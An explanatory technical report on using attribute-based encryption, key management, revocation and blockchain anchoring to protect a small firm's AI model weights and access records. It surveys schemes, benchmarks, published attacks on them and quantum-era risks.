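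**Key issue.** For the auditor, the authority picks a random number r that belongs only to her, and another random number rⱼ for each of her attributes j. Her private key consists of

D = g^((α + r)/β)

and, for each attribute,

Dⱼ = g^r · H(j)^(rⱼ) and D′ⱼ = g^(rⱼ).

**Encryption.** Let M be the value to protect, from which the recipient's computer will derive the data key. The firm's computer picks s, splits it into shares qⱼ and stores

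C̃ = M · e(g, g)^(αs) and C = h^s,

along with, for each attribute in the rule,

Cⱼ = g^(qⱼ) and C′ⱼ = H(j)^(qⱼ).

The factor e(g, g)^(αs) masks M. The firm can compute it because it knows s and the public value e(g, g)^α. The access rule stays readable, so a thief who copies the encrypted file learns that "weights-custodian" is the role to target.

**Decryption.** The auditor's computer removes the mask in four steps.

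1. For each attribute it computes e(Dⱼ, Cⱼ) / e(D′ⱼ, C′ⱼ). The parts that contain H(j) cancel, leaving e(g, g)^(r·qⱼ). In the toy example it now has e(g, g)^(47r) for "auditor" and e(g, g)^(54r) for "project 17".
2. It squares the first value and divides by the second. The exponents combine like the shares, 94r − 54r = 40r, which gives e(g, g)^(rs).
3. It pairs C with D. The β in one cancels the β in the other, and the result is e(g, g)^(αs + rs).
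4. It divides the result of step 3 by that of step 2 to get the mask e(g, g)^(αs), and divides C̃ by the mask to get M.

The custodian's computer does the same but can skip step 2, because his share is already s. Neither of them learns s, α or r as numbers.

Bethencourt and colleagues also include an optional public value, g^(1/β), that lets a keyholder make a new key for some of her own attributes. The auditor could use it to give her assistant a key for project 17 only, without asking the authority, and that key would work as well as one the authority had issued. The scheme uses this value for nothing else, so a firm that wants to know how many keys exist can leave it out, though the auditor could still lend out her own key.

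### Why two people cannot pool their keys

Suppose an auditor assigned to project 9 conspires with an engineer on project 17. Neither may open a file whose access rule is "auditor AND project 17", but together they have both attributes. If the authority gave everyone with the same attribute the same key, the two could combine their keys and open the file.

The random number r prevents this. Say the auditor's is 5 and the engineer's is 8. In step 1, her key turns the "auditor" share into the exponent 5 · 47 = 235, and his turns the "project 17" share into 8 · 54 = 432. Step 2 then gives 2 · 235 − 432 = 38. To cancel the extra term that her D leaves in step 3, they would need 5 · 40 = 200, and to cancel the one from his D they would need 8 · 40 = 320. With numbers r₁ and r₂ in general, step 2 leaves

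s(2r₁ − r₂) + 2t(r₁ − r₂),

and the unknown t disappears only if r₁ and r₂ are equal. The two cannot correct for the difference, because r appears in their keys only as a hidden exponent.

This property, collusion resistance, separates ABE from simpler ways of encrypting for several attributes at once. Bethencourt and colleagues do not count an earlier design as ABE because it lacks the property. The guarantee covers only files that none of the conspirators could open alone. It does not stop a weights custodian from sending a competitor the file or his own private key.

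The formal definition of security is a game in which an attacker may collect any number of private keys, none of which satisfies a given access rule. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length, receives one of them encrypted under that rule, and guesses which one it is. The scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can guess noticeably better than chance.

Bethencourt and colleagues proved this only for attackers who use the basic operations of the underlying arithmetic, and acknowledged that restriction as a limitation. In *FABEO*, Riepel and Wee defend the restriction, arguing that known attacks either stay within it or recover hidden exponents, which would make the underlying arithmetic unsuitable for any use. They add that phishing and weak passwords are much easier ways to break into a real system, which is hard to dispute for a firm with forty engineers.

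A large quantum computer could recover the exponents, which would make all the schemes described here insecure. Venema and colleagues left quantum-resistant versions out of their survey because these were less mature. A thief could store an encrypted file now and decrypt it if such a computer is built, so the risk is greatest for material that stays valuable for a long time, such as the applicants' personal details.

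### Numbers and exceptions in a rule

A rule can also compare numbers. Bethencourt and colleagues do this by writing a number in binary and turning each digit into an attribute. Suppose engineers have seniority levels from 0 to 15, and the firm wants to admit level 12 and above. A level-9 engineer (1001 in binary) receives the attributes "first digit 1", "second digit 0", "third digit 0" and "fourth digit 1". Only levels 12 to 15 start with 11, so the rule is "first digit 1 AND second digit 1", which her key does not satisfy. The same method allows rules about a key's expiry date, which are a common way to remove access.

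Exceptions are harder to enforce. In the 2007 scheme, gaining an attribute never reduces the files a person can open, so "NOT contractor" needs a separate attribute that the authority gives to everyone who is not a contractor. Ladd, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *Portunus*, explain that in many schemes that do support NOT, a key satisfies "NOT contractor" whenever it lacks the attribute "contractor". If the firm starts to label contractors this year, every key from earlier years lacks the label, so even contractors' old keys satisfy the rule. Their system uses named attributes with values instead. The rule becomes "status: not contractor", and a key satisfies it only if it has a status other than contractor. Old keys without a status fail until the authority replaces them.

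### A short key for a large file

Pairings are far too slow for encrypting 14 GB of weights, so the firm uses ABE only to encrypt the data key, just as it would use plain public-key encryption. In Portunus and FABEO, the encryptor and decryptor both derive the symmetric key from the mask e(g, g)^(αs), so there is no separate M to encrypt. The size of the ABE ciphertext does not depend on the size of the file. Ladd and colleagues measured about 19 KB for a rule with 50 attributes, roughly a millionth of the size of the weights. To change the rule, the firm re-encrypts the data key but not the weights, so anyone who kept the old data key can still decrypt them.

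In the 2007 scheme, each attribute in the rule adds two exponentiations when the firm encrypts, and each attribute the recipient uses adds two pairings when she decrypts. FABEO reuses random numbers across attributes, so decryption takes three pairings for a rule of any length, as long as no attribute appears in it twice. When Riepel and Wee tested a rule that required all 100 of its attributes, FABEO decrypted in 16 milliseconds, while two older schemes took almost half a second.

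The table compares those times with two measurements of the scheme that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, uses in Portunus. The Intel laptop figures come from Cloudflare's *Inside Geo Key Manager v2* (2023). The last row is X25519, a widely used form of plain public-key encryption.

| Scheme | Attributes | Computer | Key issue | Encryption | Decryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FABEO | 100 | Intel laptop | 90 ms | 180 ms | 16 ms |
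| Cloudflare's ABE | 50 | Apple M1 | 701 ms | 364 ms | 30.1 ms |
| Cloudflare's ABE | 50 | Intel laptop | 1,796 ms | 704 ms | 62.4 ms |
| X25519 | none | Apple M1 | 0.061 ms | 0.096 ms | 0.046 ms |

The rows for the two ABE schemes are not directly comparable. Cloudflare's scheme supports NOT and has a security proof under more standard assumptions, which makes it slower. Riepel and Wee calculate close to 128-bit security for one elliptic curve but ran their tests on another, because their software library did not support the first.

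On Cloudflare's Apple computer, ABE decryption took about 650 times as long as X25519, which matters to a company that answers 100,000 requests a second. An engineer who opens the weights twice a day will not notice a 30-millisecond delay, and decryption under a rule with three attributes takes less than that. Symmetric encryption of the whole file takes much longer than the ABE step. In a test on a 6.4 GB language model, described below, encryption took 137 seconds, of which ABE accounted for 0.12 seconds. At that speed, encrypting the CV firm's weights would take about five minutes, and software written for speed should take less.

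### Different keys for different parts of a model

So far, the data key decrypts either the whole model or none of it. In *SECNEURON*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2025) tried to decrypt only parts of the model. Their method is meant for customers who host a copy of a language model on their own computers, where the developer cannot supervise its use. A hospital, for example, could use the model for medical questions but not to write software.

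SECNEURON works with neurons, the small computing units inside the model, and assigns them to tasks:

1. The developer runs the model on sample texts for each task and measures how strongly each neuron responds on average. A neuron's score for a task is its response there, minus a penalty that grows with its strongest response on any other task. The neurons with the highest scores form that task's group.
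2. Neurons that matter to several tasks form separate groups, which open for a customer with permission for any one of those tasks. Neurons that belong to no task open for any customer with at least one permission.
3. Each group gets its own symmetric key, and ABE encrypts only these keys. The rule for the medical group could be "institution: hospital AND licence: true".
4. The customer downloads the encrypted model once, decrypts the groups that its attributes open, and removes the other neurons.

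The developer can therefore change a customer's permissions quickly and with little data transfer. For the 6.4 GB model with five tasks, all the ABE ciphertexts together took up 8.9 KB. Issuing a new private key took 0.006 seconds and required sending 694 bytes, compared with more than two minutes and 6.4 GB to encrypt and send the model again.

Wang and colleagues report that their method lowers accuracy on forbidden tasks to below 25% and reduces it on permitted tasks by less than 2%. On a test with malicious code, accuracy fell from 59% to 15%. Accuracy here is the share of next words, or pieces of words, that the model predicts correctly, which gives little direct evidence of whether the model can finish a job.

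Their own test with five tasks on a larger model, Gemma-2-27b, gave weaker results.

| Task | Accuracy with every task permitted | Accuracy when forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 54.0% | 21.6–28.5% |
| Email | 63.0% | 29.4% |
| Code | 82.0% | 36.7–50.8% |
| Maths | 86.4% | 47.0% |

The ranges come from different combinations of permissions. In one combination, performance on forbidden code tasks stayed at 50.8%, twice the headline limit. Some permitted tasks also lost more than 2%. When health, email and code were forbidden, maths fell from 86.4% to 82.7% and story-writing from 60.1% to 56.0%. The headline figures fit the experiments with two tasks better than those with five.

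Wang and colleagues reply that any language model can predict many next words from general patterns in text, so accuracy never reaches zero. In their example, Gemma-2-27b has an accuracy above 35% but fails to produce meaningful code for a request that could have led to ransomware. This single example does not establish what the model can do at 50.8%.

The results on personal data are more relevant to the CV firm, whose model may have memorised applicants' details. On a smaller model, with the email task forbidden, an attack that extracts personal details succeeded less than 5% of the time, down from about 30%. In a separate test, an attack that guesses whether a given collection of texts was in the training data did no better than chance.

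The threat model treats the customer as the adversary. He has the encrypted model, has permission for some tasks or none, and can inspect everything he decrypts. He tries to use the model for a forbidden task or to extract forbidden training data. Wang and colleagues exclude the theft of decrypted weights while the model is running, for which they refer to hardware protection. They also exclude groups of customers who together have permission for every task. Such a group can rebuild the original model, because at least one member can decrypt any given neuron. ABE's collusion resistance doesn't prevent this, since each customer uses only his own key and then shares what he decrypted.

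Wang and colleagues do not consider a customer who retrains the model either. The customer holds most of its neurons in readable form and can train them further, for example on code, until the skill returns. Wang and colleagues argue that recovering a forbidden task would require a search through 2¹²⁸ keys, but this is true only of recovering the encrypted neurons, and the customer can regain the skill without those exact neurons. Without a test of retraining, SECNEURON is better evidence that ABE can manage permissions inside a model with little overhead than that it can keep a skill from a determined customer.

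### Where attribute-based encryption is in use

The best-documented large deployment protects the private signing keys of websites that use Cloudflare. Cloudflare needs these keys to relay the websites' traffic from its more than 400 data centres. Some customers want their keys to work only in certain places, such as the European Union. Cloudflare copies the same database to every machine, so it could not simply withhold a key from machines elsewhere. Encrypting each key separately for every permitted data centre would have enforced the restriction, but each key would have taken up 200 times the space in Cloudflare's example of 200 European data centres.

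With Portunus, the customer writes a rule such as "country: US or region: EU". A central authority gives each machine an ABE key for its attributes when the machine first starts up. Cloudflare adds a layer to the usual arrangement by using ABE to protect a "policy key", which protects the signing keys of all customers with the same rule. Most customers choose from the same few rules, so there are far fewer policy keys than customers. A machine keeps each policy key in memory after decrypting it, so the slow ABE step rarely delays a visitor. A machine whose attributes do not fit the rule forwards the request to the nearest one that qualifies. In a sample week in December 2022, Portunus and its predecessor together handled 100,000 requests a second, about 80% of them without forwarding.

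Standards existed before this system. ETSI published two specifications in 2018, one with requirements and one with a toolkit of schemes, and named 5G networks and connected devices as likely uses. The revised toolkit, ETSI's *CYBER; Attribute Based Encryption for Attribute Based Access Control* (2021), covers four ciphertext-policy and key-policy schemes at two levels of security, according to the abstract of a 2023 talk hosted by NIST, the US standards agency. The talk's slides, ETSI (2023), describe the toolkit's standard language for writing rules as "a first attempt".

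Few organisations seem to have followed Cloudflare in adopting attribute-based encryption (ABE). Ladd and colleagues wrote in 2023 that several projects had shown interest in ABE but few had led to large-scale use, and Cloudflare said it knew of no other large access-control system built on it. Engineers can use Cloudflare's open-source code, but will find few other organisations that have run ABE for years.

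The CV firm is also much smaller than Cloudflare. Encrypting a 32-byte data key with X25519 produces 80 bytes for each recipient, so encrypting it for forty engineers takes 3,200 bytes per file. The firm can easily keep a list of forty people. ABE would help the firm little unless it began to license copies of the model to hundreds of customers who had different permissions and no constant connection to its key server.

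## Who holds the keys, and how these schemes have failed

With attribute-based encryption (ABE), a firm no longer has to trust a server to apply the access rule, but it has to trust the key authority completely. The authority makes every private key from a single master key, and anyone who has the master key can open every file.

In the 2007 scheme described above, the master key consists of β and g^α. Its holder could issue himself a key for "weights-custodian", but he doesn't need one. He raises g^α to the power 1/β and pairs the result with the component C = g^(βs) from any encrypted file. This gives

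e(C, g^(α/β)) = e(g, g)^(αs),

which is the mask on that file. The access rule plays no part in the calculation.

Cryptographers call this arrangement key escrow, and it is normal for ABE. Oualha (2025) writes in *Anonymous Authentication Using Attribute-Based Encryption* that the authority has "complete power" and that users trust it implicitly. The confidentiality of the CV firm's 14 GB of weights then depends on a secret of a few hundred bytes. A thief who copies that secret can open files from years ago on his own computer without leaving an access record.

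Some organisations want a master key that opens everything. If the only custodian of the model weights loses his private key, the firm needs another way to reach its data. It may also have to produce old documentation for an authority long after the people who wrote it have left. The aim is therefore often to keep the master key but ensure that no single person can use it.

### Sharing out the power to open everything

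Multi-authority ABE gives each issuer its own attributes and its own secret. The CV firm could issue "project 17" while an association of auditors issued "auditor", so only someone approved by both issuers could decrypt a file encrypted under "auditor AND project 17". Each key is tied to its user's identity, which should stop two people from pooling keys. A dishonest issuer can give its own attribute to anyone, but it cannot issue the other issuer's.

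How much this helps depends on the access rule. Under "(auditor AND project 17) OR weights-custodian", whoever issues "weights-custodian" can still open the file alone. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (Murshid, Sarkar and Mandal, 2026) concludes that multi-authority schemes limit each authority's power but don't eliminate the risk that an intruder takes one over.

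Another approach keeps a single set of attributes but splits the master key. *ABEAT* (Yu, Richelson and colleagues, 2026) does this in a messaging system designed for emergency services. Two authorities each hold a share of the master key, and each issues part of every user's private key. Neither can make a complete key alone, so a thief with one share cannot read the messages, but the two can cooperate to open selected messages for an audit. The whole system, which also hides who may read a message, took 211 milliseconds to encrypt for 100 recipients and 35 to decrypt, so speed is not an obstacle. The weakness is that the two authorities could collude, and two offices whose servers have the same administrator would give the CV firm little protection. Some designs spread the shares over the computers that run a blockchain.

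Registered ABE needs no issuer of private keys. Each user makes her own key pair, keeps the private key, and sends the public key to a key curator, who lists it with her attributes. The curator combines all the public keys into one short master public key. This calculation uses no secret, so anyone can repeat it. Anyone can then encrypt under a rule as before. To decrypt, a user needs her private key and a public "helper key", which the curator updates as other people join.

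The pairing-based versions need a shared string of public values before anyone can register, and its length grows with the number of users the system allows. In the earliest versions it grew with the square of that number, so raising the limit from 40 to 400 users made the string a hundred times longer. *Pairing-Based Registered ABE for Boolean Formulas with a Linear-Size CRS* (Stracovsky, Waters and Wu) reduced that increase to about ten times for rules built from AND and OR. *Towards Practical Registered ABE* (Rouselakis and Tomida, 2026) reports a master public key and a ciphertext of about 7.5 KB each, with decryption in under 0.1 seconds on a laptop.

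Registered ABE still depends on trust in the setup. In the basic scheme that Stracovsky and colleagues describe, the shared string is generated from secret random numbers, including the α that protects every file. Users have to trust that whoever generates the string destroys α. The curator could also register an accomplice as a weights custodian, although other users would see the false entry if they checked the list. A new auditor cannot open files that the firm encrypted before she registered, because the master public key did not yet include hers. Someone has to encrypt the data keys again for her, which ordinary ABE does not require.

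| Arrangement | Who can open every file | Main price |
|---|---|---|
| One authority | Anyone with the master key | Complete trust in one office |
| Several authorities | Any group whose attributes together satisfy the rule | Complicated designs, several of which attackers have broken |
| Split master key | The holders of the shares, acting together | All of them must help to issue each key |
| Registered ABE | Anyone who kept the setup secret | A long setup string, regular updates, and old files closed to new users |

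### One of forty engineers leaves

A firm that uses a key server can revoke an engineer's access by deleting her name from a list. Under ABE, she still has a private key when she leaves the firm, and it works without any server. The firm can't simply cancel her attributes, because her colleagues on project 17 have the same ones.

A small firm could start again with a new master key. At the speed Cloudflare measured for keys with 50 attributes, computing new keys for the remaining 39 engineers would take less than half a minute. The firm would also have to deliver the keys safely and re-encrypt every file's data key.

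The more common method is to put an expiry date in the rule. The rule for the weights becomes "project 17 AND January", and each month the authority issues a new month attribute to everyone who still works there. If the engineer leaves on 10 January, her key still opens new files until the end of the month. It also opens the January files for as long as they exist, unless the firm re-encrypts their data keys under "project 17 AND February".

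Chiu (2026), in *Revocation-Ready CP-ABE Key Management for Blockchain-Based IoT Data Sharing*, measured how long a laptop took to update the data keys for 200 protected files after users lost access. With about 30 revocations in three minutes, updating every key after each revocation took 1,292 seconds of computing, while updating them once a minute took 129. At about 0.2 seconds per file, the CV firm could update 200 files after one departure in about 43 seconds. In a separate trial, a contractor could decrypt all 30 data keys before he lost access but none of the 30 new versions afterwards, while two colleagues could still decrypt all the new versions.

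The trial covered only the new versions of the encrypted data keys. Chiu's design publishes these keys in an append-only log and keeps the old versions there for auditing, but it leaves the files unchanged. A contractor who can still read the log, or who copied it before he left, can decrypt an old entry with his old private key and recover a data key that still works. Chiu claims only "forward revocation", which does not undo earlier access, but the log also lets the contractor recover keys to files he never opened.

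To close this gap, the firm has to encrypt the file under a new data key and delete the old version, including backups. For the 14 GB of weights, this takes about five minutes at the speed mentioned earlier.

In proxy re-encryption, which *Enhancing Distributed Authorization With Lagrange Interpolation And Attribute-Based Encryption* (2025) recommends, the cloud host converts the encrypted data keys for the remaining users without learning the keys. Other schemes put a list of barred users inside each encrypted file, so nobody else needs a new key. However, long lists greatly increase the file's size and the computation required, according to *Fast Revocable Attribute-Based Encryption with Data Integrity for Internet of Things* (2025).

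If the former engineer can still access the firm's encrypted storage, perhaps through a friend, and the firm has deleted all superseded versions, then whether she can read the weights depends on what she kept.

| What she kept | Expiry date alone | Data key encrypted again | File replaced under a new data key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her private key | Can read existing files | Cannot | Cannot |
| The old data key | Can | Can | Cannot |
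| The old data key and the old encrypted file | Can | Can | Can read the old version |
| A decrypted copy of the weights | Can | Can | Can read the old version |

No method can recall a copy that someone has already opened. Murshid and colleagues explain that ordinary digital data can't be provably deleted, because its holder can always keep a hidden copy. They design encryption that makes deletion provable, but it stores the message in quantum states, which ordinary computers cannot hold.

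### Attacks on published schemes

In 2021 Marloes Venema and Greg Alpár presented attacks on eleven published ABE schemes, nine of them multi-authority. One was DAC-MACS, a much-cited design for cloud storage in which several authorities issue attributes. A single user could decrypt files without satisfying their access rules, and without help from another user or a dishonest authority.

De la Piedra and Venema (2021) wrote working code for three such attacks in *Practical attacks against attribute-based encryption*. Besides DAC-MACS, they broke YJ14, a multi-authority scheme, with the help of one corrupt authority, and YCT14, a scheme for small connected devices, by pooling two users' keys. All three attacks worked on the versions of the schemes in CHARM, an open-source cryptography library. The flaws were added to the public register of software vulnerabilities.

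YCT14 avoids pairings to save computing time, and other designs that do so have failed too. *Several Attacks on Attribute-Based Encryption Schemes* (Le, Le and Trinh, 2025) breaks three of them. In one, a 2018 scheme by Ding and colleagues, the private key for an attribute is an ordinary number, the sum of a secret for the attribute and a secret for the user. Suppose the attribute secrets are 100 for "engineer" and 200 for "project 17", and the user secrets are 30 for Bob and 12 for Alice. Bob has both attributes, so his keys are 130 and 230. Alice is only an engineer, and her key is 112. The difference between their engineer keys is 130 − 112 = 18. Subtracting it from Bob's other key gives 230 − 18 = 212, the key Alice would have for "project 17". This works because the keys are plain numbers, whereas in the pairing-based scheme above, the user's random number appears only as a hidden exponent.

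Le and colleagues also found a weakness in schemes that remain provably secure, including FABEO. A user can take the part of her private key that covers attributes she shares with others, mix in fresh randomness, and publish the result. The published key works for those attributes, but nobody can tell which of the people who share them made it. If all forty engineers had the attributes "engineer" and "project 17", a leaked key for those attributes could have come from any of them. The security proofs don't rule this out, because they only show that attackers cannot decrypt more than their keys allow. Le and colleagues leave fixing this as an open problem.

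### A mistake in a published proof

*Cryptanalysis and Repair of "Decentralized Multi-authority ABE for NC1 from BDH"* (Wang, 2026) presents an attack on a scheme with stronger credentials, which Datta, Komargodski and Waters published with a security proof in the *Journal of Cryptology* in 2023. In their scheme, independent authorities issue the attributes, and there is no central master key.

Under the rule "A AND B AND C", a user needs all three attributes to decrypt the content, and a separate authority issues each one. Suppose authority A is corrupt, one user has attribute B, and another has attribute C. Neither user satisfies the rule, even if authority A gives both of them its attribute. Wang showed that the three together can still recover the content every time.

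Encryption again splits a secret into shares. If the secret is 40 and the random numbers are 7 and 5, the share for A is 40 + 7 + 5 = 52, the share for B is 7, and the share for C is 5. Subtracting the shares for B and C from the share for A gives 40. To stop users from pooling their keys, the scheme adds to each share a mask that depends on the user's identity. The masks on B and C add up to the mask on A, so they cancel only if all three shares belong to the same user.

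These masks depend on two further random numbers, x₂ and x₃. The encrypted file hides both numbers under a layer that each authority's secret can remove. Authority A removes its layer and obtains g^(x₂) and g^(x₃). With these, the two users can calculate and remove the masks on their own shares, then combine the results.

The original proof was supposed to rule this out. The scheme generates its shares from a table of numbers, and the proof replaced that table with one in which the corrupt authority's row is mostly zeros and reveals nothing useful. The replacement leaves the distribution of the shares unchanged, so that part of the proof is correct. But the encrypted file also contains separate pieces for the individual columns of the table, and the replacement changes those. In Wang's example, one piece is g^(x₂) with the original table but always 1 with the replacement, so anyone with the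 corrupt authority's secret can tell them apart.

Wang's repair replaces x₂ and x₃ with complete sets of random shares of zero, which cancel when an entitled user combines them. File sizes stay the same, and existing private keys can open files encrypted in the new way. Encryption needs two more random numbers for this rule and 2,352 more for a table with 50 columns. Wang proves the repaired scheme secure against attackers who choose in advance which authorities to corrupt, which rule to attack and which keys to request. The same flaw broke two schemes that Datta and Pal published in 2023. The attack needs a table of a suitable form, so software that builds its tables in a restricted way may escape it.

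### Proofs, checking tools and repairs

Many of the broken schemes come from papers that adapted ABE to a particular use, such as cloud storage or small devices. The adaptations added authorities or removed the slow pairings, which created openings for attack. A firm should therefore be wary of a scheme that exists only in the paper proposing it, even if the paper includes a proof. The 2023 scheme appeared in a specialist journal, and its flaw went unreported for about three years.

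Defenders of ABE can answer that the older, simpler designs have held up much better and that checking has improved. *ACABELLA*, by de la Piedra, Venema and Alpár, presents a tool that analyses the algebra of a pairing-based scheme, usually within seconds. The tool looks for a security proof that a person can check with simple linear algebra. If it finds none, it tries to construct an attack, including attacks on multi-authority schemes.

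Methods for checking these schemes can also be flawed. De la Piedra and colleagues broke a scheme produced by an earlier framework that had its own automatic checking tool. That tool tested schemes only against attackers with a single private key, and its designers had wrongly argued that this was enough to rule out collusion. ACABELLA analyses only a scheme's design, so it would not find a programming error or a badly stored master key.

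Wang's repair takes little work for new files because users keep their keys. It does not protect files encrypted with the old method that a thief has already copied.

### Copies that outlast the encryption

A thief may copy an encrypted file now to open it years later, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later". The CV firm faces this risk for at least the ten years it has to keep its technical documentation.

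The most discussed threat is a large quantum computer running Shor's algorithm, which can recover a from g^a. In the 2007 scheme, the thief would apply it to C = h^s to find s, then raise the public value e(g, g)^α to the power s to get the mask. He would need one run per file and no private key. With a few more runs on any one private key, he could calculate the master key.

The estimated size of the quantum computer needed fell sharply in 2026. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, its basic units of storage, could break a key on Bitcoin's 256-bit elliptic curve in minutes. Earlier estimates were nearly 20 times higher. The team withheld the details of the attack and published a cryptographic proof that it works, but *Optimized Point Addition Circuits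 for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026) published a design openly in June. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) gives a much lower minimum for machines that use single atoms as qubits, which are generally slower.

None of these figures is for a pairing-based scheme. The curves commonly used for pairings have coordinates of about 381 bits instead of 256, so an attack would need a larger machine, but the same algorithm applies. Existing quantum computers have between hundreds and a few thousand physical qubits and make too many errors, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues, 2026).

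The symmetric encryption of the file itself is much safer against quantum attack than the ABE layer around the data key. Żarski and colleagues estimate that a quantum attack on AES-128, a standard symmetric cipher, would take about 2⁶⁴ sequential steps, and several national agencies recommend the stronger AES-256 for long-term secrets.

The main candidates to replace pairings use lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Their security depends on how hard it is to find short distances in such a grid, and nobody knows an efficient quantum method for this. ML-KEM, a lattice-based replacement for ordinary public-key encryption, has been a US standard since August 2024. It takes about 1.1 KB per recipient, so the firm could encrypt a data key for all forty engineers in about 45 KB.

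Lattice-based ABE is much less mature. Researchers have built working versions of some ordinary schemes, but Wang notes that an attack later broke one from 2013. Stracovsky and colleagues know of no successful implementation of the techniques behind lattice-based registered ABE, whose security also depends on newer assumptions. Murshid and colleagues note that researchers are now questioning one family of these assumptions. NIST's three published post-quantum standards cover key exchange and signatures, not ABE. A firm with documents to protect into the late 2030s therefore has good reason to choose ML-KEM and a list of recipients over pairing-based ABE.

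Old keys can also be broken without a quantum computer. RSA, a widely used form of public-key encryption, is secure only while nobody can factor a very large number. Shorter keys use smaller numbers, which are easier to factor, so NIST has not let US federal agencies encrypt new data with 1,024-bit RSA keys since the end of 2013. If the CV firm once protected its backups with a 1,024-bit key, it can re-encrypt them with a longer one, but any copy already stolen will still have only the old protection.

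Old ABE software can have the same problem, because a pairing is secure only if its curve is large enough. In *ABE Squared*, De la Piedra, Venema and Alpár (2022) found that many published speed comparisons of ABE schemes use barely optimised code or curves that are no longer secure enough. A firm that reuses code from these comparisons may also adopt a weak curve.

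## What a blockchain adds to the records and to the encryption

Outsiders have reason to trust the CV firm's log only if someone outside the firm keeps its summary hashes, and the security of the firm's encryption depends on the people who hold the keys. Many proposals use a blockchain both to store the hashes and to manage the keys. A blockchain is good at storing hashes but cannot keep a key secret, although the people who run it can each hold a piece of one.

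### Public and permissioned blockchains

A blockchain is a hash chain stored in full on many computers, called nodes. The nodes group new entries into blocks, each containing the hash of the previous block, and follow a common rule to agree on the next block. If the owner of one node edits an old entry, the hashes in that copy no longer match those in the others, and the other nodes ignore it.

On a public blockchain such as Ethereum, anyone can run a node, read every entry and add new ones for a fee. Ethereum's nodes vote in proportion to the money their owners have deposited, because with one vote per computer, one person could run thousands of computers to get more votes. An owner who signs two conflicting blocks loses part of the deposit, so rewriting old blocks would cost a very large sum. Space on the main chain is expensive, so cheaper "layer-2" chains process entries separately and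 post the results to the main chain in batches.

On a permissioned blockchain, a fixed group of organisations runs the nodes and decides who may read the log. The voting rules that protect such chains against cheating generally work only if fewer than a third of the nodes cheat, so a chain that has to withstand one dishonest member needs at least four members. The CV firm, its auditor and the national authority would therefore need a fourth organisation to join them.

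A smart contract is a program stored on the blockchain. Every node runs it on the same inputs and has to get the same result. A contract could, for example, hold the list of people who may open the weights, check each request against the list and record the decision.

Anchoring puts much less data on the chain. The firm keeps its access records in its own Merkle tree and publishes only the 32-byte root, perhaps once an hour. Anyone who later receives a record and its inclusion proof can check them against the published root, which the firm can no longer change.

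### The argument for using one

Amin (2026), in *Blockchain-Based Trusted Data Sharing Framework for Secure and Auditable AI Model Training*, starts from the problem that insiders can alter ordinary database logs. Other advocates of blockchains for AI Act compliance add that a company, its auditors and its regulators need one history that none of them controls. Many parties maintain a blockchain and none can rewrite the log alone, so all three could rely on it. A smart contract on the same chain could also apply the rule for who may decrypt a file.

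The worry about insiders is justified, but a blockchain, like any tamper-evident log, preserves false entries and omits events that bypass the logging software. Advocates accept that a blockchain cannot make data accurate.

The parties may, however, be able to find a record keeper they all trust. The CV firm hires its auditor, and their contract can name an outside witness whom both accept. The national authority can also keep the firm's summary hashes. EU law recognises "qualified" time-stamping services, whose stamps courts presume to be accurate. A neutral keeper is harder to find when two companies in different countries have a dispute over a leaked model and never agreed on a keeper beforehand.

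A public chain can fill that gap, but only for what the firm publishes. The firm decides what to anchor and when, and it still has to store the records, because nobody can reconstruct the entries from a root. On a permissioned chain, the protection depends on who runs the nodes. If the firm, its subsidiary, its cloud host and its IT contractor each run one, the chain has the minimum of four nodes, but the firm could probably persuade the other three operators to help rewrite it.

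The case for a blockchain is weakest where it moves from recording access to controlling it. Every node has to run the contract, so every node can read its data, and on a public chain so can everyone else. Advocates concede that access control therefore still needs a central component, and that users must trust whoever stores the files to release them only when the contract allows it. The contract writes "allowed" or "denied" into the log, but a storage server outside the chain has to act on that answer, and the server's administrator can release the file without waiting for it.

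Amin's design shows this division of labour. A permissioned chain holds 3 to 5 KB about each training dataset, including its hash, owner and access rules, while the data itself (100 MB to 2 GB) stays in ordinary or distributed storage. A contract checks and logs every request, whether or not it grants access. Before training, the software hashes the data again and compares the result with the hash on the chain. In simulated tests the contract refused all 147 requests that broke the rules. Amin acknowledges that any correct program would do so, and that the result is therefore not evidence of security against a real attacker. The framework does not cover theft of the weights during training, or distillation, in which a rival trains a new model on the system's answers.

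Some advocates go further and propose that the blockchain itself store and manage private keys. Every node's operator could copy a key stored on the chain in readable form, and a key stored in encrypted form would need a second key, kept somewhere else, to unlock it. The same proposal mentions digital wallets and key management systems, but these are ordinary software or devices outside the chain, and the keys would actually be stored there. A chain can usefully manage public information, such as which public key belongs to an auditor and when her role ended. A key server could check that information before releasing anything, and an outsider could later check whether the release was allowed.

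### What anchoring costs and detects

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, measured what anchoring costs. Their system records the actions of AI agents, programs that carry out long series of steps on their own, but an event in its log could just as well be an engineer opening a file. The recorder links events in a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree over every hundred. It then combines the tree's root Mₜ with the previous published value:

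Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁).

A smart contract of about 30 lines stores Rₜ on the chain with a batch number, the sender's address and the time. Each Rₜ depends on the previous one, so deleting a whole batch leaves a visible break in the sequence.

Recording an event with all protections switched on took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes. Bindschaedler and colleagues present these numbers as the overhead, but their measurements show that the figures are totals, which include the 20 microseconds and 272 bytes that plain logging takes without protection. About one event in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds, because the recorder then had to seal a batch and sign the transaction for the chain. A production system could do this in the background.

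The cost depends on how often the firm publishes and which chain it uses. The table gives the cost of anchoring 100,000 events that arrive at one per second.

| Events per anchor | Time between anchors | Main Ethereum chain | Layer-2 chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

The computation figure comes from 100 real transactions on a test network, but the fees are assumptions, and fees on these chains vary a lot. At the same prices, the CV firm could anchor one root an hour for about $20 a year on a layer-2 chain, or about $60,000 a year on the main chain.

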